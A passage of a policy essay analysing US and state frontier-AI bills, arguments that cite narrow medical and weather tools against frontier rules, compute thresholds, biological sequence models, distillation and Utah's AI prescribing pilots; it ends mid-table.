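Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a smaller bill, H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill, which went to two House committees on 23 July.

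The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the 2020 federal definition of AI and narrows it with California's definition of a frontier model, including its generality requirement and its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The text dated 22 July misprints the threshold as "10 × 26", which is 260 operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the correct figure. Fitting the sepsis score took far more than 260 operations, as did training the mammogram network and the flood model. Even so, none of them would count as a frontier model under the misprinted threshold, because none is designed for generality.

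The bill has three tiers of developer. Spending and revenue include those of affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or started to | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
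| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed organisation to keep assessing its safeguards |

It is sensible to count spending as well as revenue. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $100 million in revenue could train a very capable model, yet California's revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act would put it in the middle tier, and OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top one.

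A new Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The official could therefore exempt models that turned out to be harmless, but could not extend the rules to a small model that turned out to be dangerous. Distilled models would largely fall outside the rules, as they do in California and New York.

The bill's emergency powers are wider in this respect. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The suspension would also apply to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, unless the order provided otherwise. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so an unrelated company that had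 distilled the model on its own might not be bound.

The bill also defines a developer's safeguards as adequate if the expected benefits of "a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits and risks must come from the same model, so OpenAI could cite what GPT-6 Astra does for hospitals but not what a separate mammogram network does.

The July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning frontier catastrophic risk. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples, but states had already passed those laws, so it is unclear how the word "new" applies to them. The bill would preserve general laws, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting children, and states' rules for their own use of AI. Colorado's law on automated decisions should therefore survive, as should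 a state rule on how hospitals use sepsis scores.

Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, also repeated the old slogan, welcoming uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The summary from Trahan's office, however, lists three states with frontier safety laws.

### The bills of late 2026

By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other proposals on frontier models had appeared. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares the three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.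 Of the three, only the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The July bill would have barred states from exceeding the federal frontier rules. The December versions make those rules a minimum instead, so California could keep any part of SB 53 that demanded more.

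| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Effect on a state rule for sepsis scores | Effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most laws on AI or automated decisions, for ten years | Frozen, unless an exception applied | Frozen |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Frozen if it concerned how Epic builds the score | Frozen |
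| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | None | Largely displaced |
| FRONTIER Act (revised), MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | No stronger state laws | None | Stronger rules survive |

The main proposals in Congress have moved from a broad definition of AI to narrow ones, but none of these bills is law, and the federal definition is still the one from 2020. The narrower definitions didn't make preemption steadily milder for frontier laws, since the July bill left sepsis scores alone and directly targeted SB 53. The narrower definitions did make the disagreement clearer, because a supporter of the July bill had to argue that federal frontier rules would be better than California's, and the number of state laws on deepfakes was irrelevant to that argument.

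## Are the benefits of prediction tools used to oppose frontier rules?

The count of a thousand AI bills is misleading because "AI bill" covers too much, and success stories about AI can be misleading for the same reason. Some opponents of frontier rules have cited the benefits of narrow tools that those rules would not cover, but clear cases seem uncommon. Most opponents object on other grounds, such as liability, compelled speech or harm to open-source software.

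### A test for clear instances

An argument is a clear instance if it meets three conditions:

- The speaker opposes a named frontier rule.
- The speaker supports this with a benefit from a specific narrow tool.
- The rule would not apply to that tool.

The last condition leaves out ordinary complaints about over-inclusion, such as a hospital's objection to a bill that would regulate its sepsis score.

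Of about twenty letters, speeches, advertisements and essays from 2023 to 2026, none meets the test if a "specific" tool means a named product. Two meet it if a recognisable kind of software is enough, and both attack SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. These documents are a small part of a large debate, so there may well be other examples.

### Two attacks on SB 1047

The better example is Reason Foundation's *Why California’s AI bill could hurt more than it helps*, a column the libertarian think tank published while SB 1047 was before the legislature. It warns that the bill would slow AI advances in health care, education and other fields. Its main medical evidence is that AI has "revolutionized diagnostics with algorithms" that detect cancer and heart conditions with increasing accuracy.

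SB 1047 would not have applied to those algorithms. The mammogram network took around 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about a millionth of the bill's threshold. The Reason Foundation argues that the bill could reach further than its sponsors intended, because the draft at that time also covered models with "similar capabilities". That was a reasonable worry for a start-up with a small but very good language model. But that wording would not have covered the mammogram network, which only reads scans and can't do most of what a frontier model does.

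*Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership*, by the internet companies' trade association NetChoice, uses almost the same example. NetChoice predicted that developers would stop sharing open-source models for fear of lawsuits, and it credited open-source AI with "breakthroughs like detecting diseases, cancer and heart conditions". This argument is slightly better because it includes a way that a rule for large models could affect medical software. If researchers adapted a cancer detector from a large open model and the developer then stopped releasing such models, the next detector would be harder to build. But NetChoice doesn't identify any detector built this way.

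NetChoice also claims that the bill's definition of AI could cover photo editing and text-to-speech. The definition probably did cover them, but it was only the scope definition, and ordinary photo-editing software falls far below the bill's thresholds for compute and cost.

### Arguments that come close

Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, opposed New York's RAISE Act in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. Miller cites Google DeepMind and Yale University's discovery of a possible new route to cancer therapies. Google built the model behind that discovery on Gemma, its family of open language models, so the model isn't clearly a narrow tool. Miller also warns that the act might lead developers to restrict access to open models, and that companies might avoid joint projects with New York universities because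 the act's exemption for academic research was too vague to protect them.

Eight organisations and one individual made a broader version of this argument in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) dates the letter to 12 May 2025. The signatories point to New York start-ups whose models speed up drug discovery or help cities plan infrastructure, and warn of "a slowdown of the entire AI stack" (all layers of software from underlying models to finished products). Some of those start-ups may make narrow tools, but the letter doesn't name any. The signatories claim that the start-ups' products depend on larger models, a factual claim that could be checked.

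*Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an American Innovators Network campaign page against the same act, says that early regulation could block uses of AI in "healthcare, education, and climate research", but it doesn't name any tools.

In early 2024 TechNet, a trade group for technology executives, ran an advertisement called "This is AI" in California, Colorado, Florida and New York as part of a $25 million campaign. The advertisement shows narrow tools helping doctors detect cancer early and scientists predict severe weather. TechNet said it had chosen states that were considering AI legislation, but its announcement doesn't name a frontier bill, so the advertisement may not have been aimed at frontier rules. Linda Moore, TechNet's president, added that "we've been using AI safely and responsibly for decades", which can be true only of older kinds of software because frontier language models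 didn't exist decades ago.

TechNet later took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In October 2025, the month after Newsom signed the bill, TechNet's *AI in Action* (2025) promoted Mirai, a model that uses one mammogram to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer up to five years ahead. TechNet's praise for Mirai isn't an argument against SB 53 unless TechNet presents it as one, though a reader who saw both might connect them.

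### What most opponents argued instead

In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (August 2024), the National Venture Capital Association warned that the bill would hold back a field with "immense promise for improving medicine" and addressing climate change. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* contains a nearly identical sentence. Much of the letters' other wording also matches, which suggests that one was based on the other or both were based on a common draft. "Improving medicine" is too general to pass the test, and it is a single phrase in letters mostly about liability, cost and start-ups leaving California.

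The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (22 August 2024) also appeals to benefits, but from roughly the kind of software the bill addressed. It cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The estimate may be far too high, and SB 1047 would have covered only the largest generative models, but the benefits of language models are at least relevant to a rule about them. The California Chamber of Commerce's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (6 September 2024) objects to "unrealistic guarantees", liability regardless of fault and compulsory shutdown switches.

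The letters about SB 53 are similar. The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI, complained in August that the bill regulated foundation models without considering what people use them for. The Alliance mentioned health care, but as something companies use foundation models for, alongside writing emails and inventing recipes.

The Consumer Technology Association wrote to Newsom the same month about several bills, and it did not use the benefits of medical AI to argue against SB 53, the frontier bill (CTA, 2025). It cited better health outcomes as a reason to oppose SB 503, a bill about AI in health care. Against SB 53, it objected to outside audits and the timing of transparency reports, and argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague.

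In New York, Hedger (2025) argued on NetChoice's behalf in *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* that requiring companies to describe how they reduce the risk of critical harm would compel speech. Hedger summed up the bill's dangers as legal and financial risk, "ill-defined standards" and misplaced liability. In its *Statement in Opposition to NY RAISE Act* (2025), the AI Alliance spoke for open-source developers, academics and nonprofits who feared the bill's effect on frontier laboratories.

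### Speeches for the 2025 moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026) records a hearing on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Representative John Joyce, reading a statement for the committee's chairman, said that AI could transform everything from drug research to the energy grid, then warned about a thousand state bills. Representative Diana Harshbarger mentioned radiology.

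These remarks fail the test because the moratorium would have frozen many state rules for radiology software as well as rules for frontier models, so the benefits of that software were relevant. But those benefits could give a member a reason to freeze only the rules for radiology tools, not a law like SB 53. Representative Frank Pallone, who opposed the moratorium, pointed out in a statement that the House's own AI task force had advised Congress to be precise about definitions if it preempted state laws.

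Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, told the same hearing about Hippocratic AI, a portfolio company that makes software for nurses. Bhargava said that hospitals with overworked nurses have 7% more deaths. That figure is about overwork and doesn't show that the software prevents any deaths. Bhargava proposed letting companies try medical AI under government observation and then writing rules based on the results, and did not use the figure to oppose all regulation.

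A speaker can also change the meaning of "AI" without opposing any rule. Representative Nancy Mace opened a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation by talking about algorithms that predict weather, recommend medicines and help farmers. In her next paragraph, she described a race for leadership in AI, with American companies "at the frontier". "AI" seems to have a different meaning there, since almost nobody thinks the United States is in a race over crop forecasts.

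### Advertisements and a manifesto

Leading the Future is a super PAC backed by the AI industry, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums. It started in the summer of 2025 with more than $100 million. That November it launched a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Its offshoot, Build American AI, was set up to run policy advertisements, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, justified the campaign by citing public demand for "a uniform national approach". His argument is about which government should write the rules, so it isn't an example of using the benefits of prediction tools to oppose frontier rules.

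The best-known claim that slowing AI would kill people is in Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, wrote that AI "can save lives — if we let it", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). In a stronger passage quoted by 404 Media, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder".

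The manifesto doesn't tie this claim to a particular rule or tool, and the claim is partly about AI that doesn't exist yet. But it depends on the same broad use of the word "AI". Fortune (2023) noticed this at once and asked whether anyone was seriously calling for "a deceleration of AI in science and medicine".

The most prominent campaign to slow AI in 2023 targeted frontier models rather than prediction tools. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. The institute's October 2025 statement goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Yet the statement opens by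 saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. It describes superintelligence as AI that could outperform all humans at essentially every mental task, which excludes a network that only reads mammograms, however accurate it becomes.

The table applies the three conditions to the arguments that come closest.

| Argument | Opposes a named frontier rule? | Cites a specific narrow tool? | Would the rule miss the tool? | Result |
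|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | Yes, SB 1047 | A kind of tool | Yes | Clear on the looser reading |
| NetChoice | Yes, SB 1047 | A kind of tool | Yes, at least directly | Clear on the looser reading |
| Miller in amNewYork | Yes, the RAISE Act | Not clearly narrow | Very probably | Doubtful |
| Coalition letter from the R Street Institute | Yes, the RAISE Act | Types of use, with no tool named | Unclear | Doubtful |
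| "This is AI" by TechNet | No | Kinds of tool | No rule to test | Failed |
| Speeches for the moratorium | No, they support a freeze on state laws | Kinds of tool | No, the state rules at stake include rules for such tools | Failed |
| Andreessen's manifesto | No | No | No rule to test | Failed |

### The argument in premises

The argument that these examples share has two premises and a conclusion:

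1. AI saves lives.
2. The rule slows AI.
3. Therefore, the rule costs lives.

The conclusion follows only if "AI" means the same thing throughout. In the Reason Foundation's column, the benefits to patients come from software that reads scans, while SB 1047 would have slowed models that cost over $100 million to train.

| What "AI" means | "AI saves lives" | "The rule slows AI" | Does the conclusion follow? |
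|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools in both premises | Plausible for some tools | False, unless the rule affects them indirectly | Yes, if both premises are true |
| Frontier models in both premises | Needs its own evidence | Plausible, depending on the rule | Yes, if both premises are true |
| Narrow tools, then frontier models | Plausible for some tools | Plausible, depending on the rule | No |

Even "AI saves lives" needs some care for narrow tools. The Swedish mammography trial found more cancers, but it didn't count deaths.

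"The rule slows AI" can also be said of very different rules. SB 53's publishing duties probably delay a model much less than the MONITOR Act's requirement of government approval would.

Even a valid version of this argument would leave out the lives that the rule might save. Suppose frontier models would save 120,000 lives a year and a rule delayed that benefit by a month. About 10,000 people would die because of the delay. If the rule also lowered by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would kill two million people, it would save 20,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, and opponents of the rule could reasonably choose others that reverse the result. But someone who counts only the deaths from the delay hasn't shown that the rule does more harm than good.

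### How opponents could repair it

The most promising repair is to drop the narrow tools and argue from what general-purpose models do themselves. The discovery by Google and Yale is a good start, because a model built from a language model suggested a new approach to treating cancer. However, a promising pathway is a long way from a treatment, and that model is too small for the frontier rules. It has 27 billion parameters, so reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take

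10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 600 trillion. Opponents would need trials in which patients did better because their doctors used a general-purpose model, along with evidence that a model below the threshold couldn't have done the same job. This evidence may well arrive as the models improve, and it would make the case against slow approval procedures much stronger.

Frontier laboratories also build narrow tools. Google develops both Gemini and the flood forecasts, so high enough compliance costs could take money or engineers away from flood forecasting. This seems unlikely under a law like SB 53, since Google's 2024 flood model cost so little to train and the company has enormous revenue. Evidence that a laboratory cancelled or delayed a narrow project because of a frontier rule would establish the effect for that project. Comparing such laboratories with companies that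 make similar tools but no frontier models would show whether there was a wider pattern.

Loose drafting is a more serious problem. The American Innovators Network points out that the original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost only $5 million to make, a provision New York later removed. It weakens its case by also claiming that every start-up would eventually be covered because its training costs would add up to $100 million over the company's life. A start-up could have spent that much on small models without ever training a frontier model, in which case the act would not have applied.

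In its SB 1047 letter, the R Street Institute complains that as computing gets cheaper, a competitor could train an equally large model six months later for less than $100 million and escape regulation. That is a fair criticism of the cost threshold, but it is also a reason to expect the bill to cover fewer start-ups over time. To show that a rule reaches small developers, opponents should name a company and show that its model meets the rule's definitions. Even then, a small developer's model isn't necessarily a narrow tool. A start-up with a distilled chatbot may have a good objection to a frontier rule, but the chatbot is still a general-purpose model.

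The opponents' best argument is probably that the costs of frontier rules spread through shared models, staff and investment. In *Fortune* (2024), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that SB 1047 would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies because they depend on open models released by larger companies. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and writer, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that most of the requirements applied only to the largest models. He also understood the latest draft to exempt open models from the shutdown requirement once they had left the developer's control.

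Marcus was right about who had the legal duties, but that doesn't fully answer Li. A company that fears being sued over an open model may stop releasing it, and universities would then lose access even though the law never mentions them. How much this matters depends on the tool. Epic could fit its first sepsis score again without any language model. Google's flash-flood forecaster is more exposed, because Google used Gemini to extract past floods from news reports. But a month's delay to a new Gemini would have delayed the forecaster by at most about a month, and not at all if an older model could extract the floods well enough.

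SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so researchers can now check whether the developers it covers released fewer open models afterwards, and whether makers of medical or weather tools lost something they had been using. Investment totals would be much weaker evidence. NVCA reports that California's AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, but interest rates or a stock-market boom could change such a figure as easily as a law could.

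### The same mistake in reverse

At the May 2025 hearing, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, opposed the moratorium by citing failures of narrow systems. One system had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas. Another had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment-insurance fraud. Kak distinguished these systems, which she said "aren't used by people but are used on them", from chatbots.

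Kak's examples, like Harshbarger's radiology example, were relevant because the moratorium would have blocked many state rules for such systems. The failures Kak cited were therefore reasons to oppose it. It would be a mistake to use the Michigan case as an argument for SB 53, which would not have helped anyone the Michigan system accused.

Supporters of frontier rules do blur the benefits of prediction tools with those of frontier models. A California State Senate press release about SB 53, on the page of the bill's author, Scott Wiener, lists medical diagnostics and wildfire prediction among recent AI breakthroughs. This does little harm, because the case for the bill rests on risks from frontier models and would be as strong without the list. An advertising campaign described by The National (2026) has a more confusing slogan. The advertisements express concern about children growing up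 with artificial friends and teachers, and about machines replacing the hands that built America. Their closing slogan, "Protect what's human, regulate AI", would also apply to AI used for river forecasts if taken literally.

Other people use present harms to dismiss frontier risks. Representative Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), partly because it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. An article in The Nation (2024) compares this to rejecting a bill about wildfires because it doesn't address floods. The article adds that California had introduced over 50 AI bills that year, many of them about the risks that critics said SB 1047 ignored.

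The comparison is fair, though there is a stronger version of Lofgren's objection. Legislators' time and agencies' staff are limited, so a bill about unlikely disasters could delay work on existing problems. Critics would have to show that the frontier bill displaced another one, which looks doubtful in California given the number of other bills.

Arguing that AI is too weak to be dangerous because Epic's score missed sepsis patients would be a cruder form of the mistake. The score is a regression, and its poor record in hospitals is not evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra can break into a computer.

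### Does the word itself change opinions?

Markus Langer and colleagues tested whether people judge the same software differently when its name changes. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) reports two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, on systems that make or support decisions about people. The researchers used different terms for the system, such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

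Participants in earlier studies were often told that a system would help with a medical or management decision, but not how it worked. People who know nothing else about a system have to rely on whatever stands out in the description, which is sometimes only its name. Viewers of a 30-second advertisement about "AI" that detects cancer are in much the same position.

That doesn't show that the word changes anyone's view of frontier rules. Trust in a decision tool differs from support for a law, and a legislator who has read SB 53 knows much more about the subject than a participant given a one-paragraph description. A more direct experiment would give everyone the same accurate summary of SB 53 and the same results from the Swedish cancer trial. Half the participants would read that "AI" had found the extra cancers, and the other half that "software for reading mammograms" had. If the first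 group were less willing to support the law, the word "AI" would have reduced their support. Adding a sentence saying that the law doesn't apply to mammogram software would then show how easily people can correct the mistake.

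## Systems that fit neither side

Laws on frontier models mostly assume that narrow tools are less dangerous than general-purpose models. That is true of the sepsis score, the mammogram network and the flood forecaster, but less clearly true of specialised models that work with DNA and proteins. A general-purpose model can also be very capable and still fall below a compute threshold. Some companies sell general-purpose models as medical products with one narrow use.

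### Models of DNA and proteins

Evo 2 is a DNA model from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California. It learned by predicting the next letter in genomes from all forms of life, much as a language model learns by predicting the next token. Biologists can use it to estimate whether a mutation is probably harmful, or to generate new stretches of DNA. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, it proposes the rest.

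The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. NVIDIA puts its training data at 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Counting each letter as a token, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

NVIDIA also reports that the training used 2,048 of its H100 chips. Running at a third of their top speed, the chips would have needed a little over five weeks, so the estimate is plausible. The estimate is about twice the figure for ESM3 and at least 400,000 times the figure for Google's 2024 flood model.

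CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* distinguishes two dangers. Language models could help novices find the information they need for a biological attack. Design tools could help people develop pathogens that are entirely new or more harmful than existing ones. CSIS cites Evo 2 as a sign of how quickly such tools are advancing, but it warns about more capable successors. A computer design is also far from a working organism, which someone would still have to make in a laboratory.

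Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. They also released the model openly, including the code and the training data, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). The open release is very useful to biologists, but it means nobody can recall the model.

Of the rules covered so far, only President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had a threshold meant for biological sequence models. It set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, which Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* discusses. ESM3 was trained with about ten times that many operations and Evo 2 with about twenty times. But Evo 2 came out on 19 February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order, and the later orders on AI contain no equivalent threshold.

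The EU's test for general-purpose models gives a less certain answer. Both models pass the compute part, which is also set at 10²³ FLOP, but they probably fail the output part. The European Commission's reasons for singling out language hardly apply to DNA, since users can't communicate or reason with it, although one could argue that a DNA sequence is text because it is a string of letters. The Commission could still make an exception and treat Evo 2 as general-purpose, since its developers aimed for a generalist model, but it would have to accept that many different tasks within biology make a "wide range". The same problem is the main obstacle to the proposal to designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

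California's SB 53 excludes both models more clearly. Evo 2 used about a fiftieth of the compute needed to meet the law's threshold, and ESM3 about a hundredth. Both would probably also fail its generality requirement, although Evo 2's developers call it a biological foundation model.

The revoked order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, which was sensible because smaller models might be dangerous in that field. But the threshold was crude. It would have covered a large model that designed enzymes for laundry detergent, but not the 2022 drug-design system that proposed chemical weapons, which worked with small molecules and needed far less compute. The burden on the detergent company would have been tolerable because the order required only reports. The same threshold would be much harder to defend in a law that required a licence.

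### Distilled models

A distilled model, or "student", learns to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher", which often writes out its reasoning as well.

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. One of these students, with 32 billion parameters, scored 73% on a difficult American mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and no teacher scored 47%. Both scores are nearly two years old and low by current standards, but the comparison is still informative. The better result depended on R1, and the student's compute count doesn't include the large amount of compute used to train R1.

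R1 is a large model, but training it took fairly little compute. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a thirtieth of California's threshold, even though the California committee that analysed SB 53 listed R1 as an example of a frontier model.

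Small models are also harder to supervise once they are in use. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out, distillation makes it easier for people to run capable models on their own hardware, where the original developer can't monitor them or cut off access.

### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each question. The model might write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. OpenAI made this approach prominent in September 2024 with o1. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly too small to be covered by SB 1047.

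According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing compute thresholds exclude the computation a model does when it is used. The paper suggests that an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, but a gap that large would take a model from above SB 53's threshold to well below the EU's upper one.

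Researchers dispute how much a model can gain from using more computation to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2024 lecture in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the gain from reasoning to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. Ord (2025) is more cautious in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, though he notes that OpenAI ran its o3 model with 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini. Performance tends to level off until researchers find new ways to use the extra computation, so most of a 100,000-fold increase might be wasted on a model like GPT-4. Old models therefore don't become dangerous just because someone runs them on more chips. The worry is mainly about models trained to reason at length.

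The obvious response is to count computation at the time of use as well, but a total would measure the wrong thing. Answering a question takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since the model no longer has to work out corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore use

2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

for an answer of a thousand tokens. At a billion answers a day, it would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 500 days without having become any more capable. A popular chatbot would cross the threshold, while a hacking agent that one group used intensively might not.

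A limit on computation per task would make more sense, but the user often decides how much computation to use, and the developer of an open model may never find out. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes further problems. Several organisations can run the same agent without knowing about each other, and one agent can reuse results that another computed earlier. An agent can also search at length for a good series of steps, then train its language model to produce them directly, after which the same work takes little computation.

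Ord suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ and adding a smaller one for some other systems. This could cover a model like R1, but also more small developers.

### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker set out the main case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. Many later objections extend this argument. Caputo (2025), for example, asks what happens to rules that depend on ever larger initial training runs if developers stop relying on such runs.

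Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence the same year, in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a poor measure of danger and would use it only to choose which models officials should examine more closely. They would base the heavier duties on what the examination found. Compute suits that purpose because developers know it early and outsiders can in principle verify it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. It also limits its claim about capability to models of a given type, which matters because Evo 2 and a chatbot trained with equal compute wouldn't be equally dangerous.

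The available figures fit both positions to some extent.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (EU, systemic risk)? | Over 10²⁶ (California and New York)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before the reasoning training | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes |
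| GPT-6 Astra | 6 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Very probably |

Compute still identifies many of the largest developers' models. But ranking models by compute would be misleading, since GPT-5 probably surpassed GPT-4.5 with less compute, and GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than Grok 4 with a similar amount.

The defence works only if somebody can correct the filter's mistakes. A harmless model that the filter catches can be released after examination, but a dangerous model that it misses won't be examined unless an official has the power to add it by hand. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports the EU's threshold better than California's or New York's, because no official in those states has that power.

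Updating the number is another weak point. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, wants Congress to direct a federal centre for AI standards to maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead. An American agency would need clear authority to do this. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the end of *Chevron* deference, the doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Without that deference, a developer has a better chance of persuading a judge that the agency stretched the definition too far.

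Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody has settled what to count. A training run may fail halfway and restart, or a developer may use one model to write training data for the next. If models begin to learn continuously from use, training will have no clear end. They warn that states could answer such questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another. Even in California and New York, which share the same wording, courts could interpret it differently.

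### Prescriptions from a language model

In October 2026, Utah allowed software from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The software can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

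Choosing a cream is about as narrow as a medical job gets, and Utah's permission depends on that job. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla, relaxes some state rules for twelve months, but only for the services in the company's proposal. The clauses that grant the permission apply whether a language model or a set of decision trees chooses the cream. Nolla must still obey every law that the agreement doesn't waive and get any permits that other agencies require. It also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm.

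More is known about the technology of Doctronic, which Utah allowed in January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions. It is based on a large language model, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot that covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, with physicians reviewing the output for the first 250 patients. In Doctronic's own study of urgent-care cases, the system matched human clinicians' diagnoses four times out of five and their treatment plans 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the Swedish mammography trial, because agreeing with a clinician isn't the same as being right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

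Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that medical device law suits software whose performance regulators can measure on a fixed set of tasks. The law has trouble with general-purpose models, because a single model can interpret laboratory results, choose doses and advise patients. When the institute wrote, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not authorised any generative model, partly because companies work hard to keep their products from counting as devices. They can do this by limiting the software to advising a clinician who can check its reasoning, since Congress exempted some tools of that kind. Software that prescribes by itself would be much less likely to qualify for the exemption.

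If a company in Utah builds a prescribing service on GPT-6 Astra and gets permission to treat patients in Colorado, several laws could apply to the same prescription, each for a different reason.

| What the law regulates | Who has the duties | Law |
|---|---|---|
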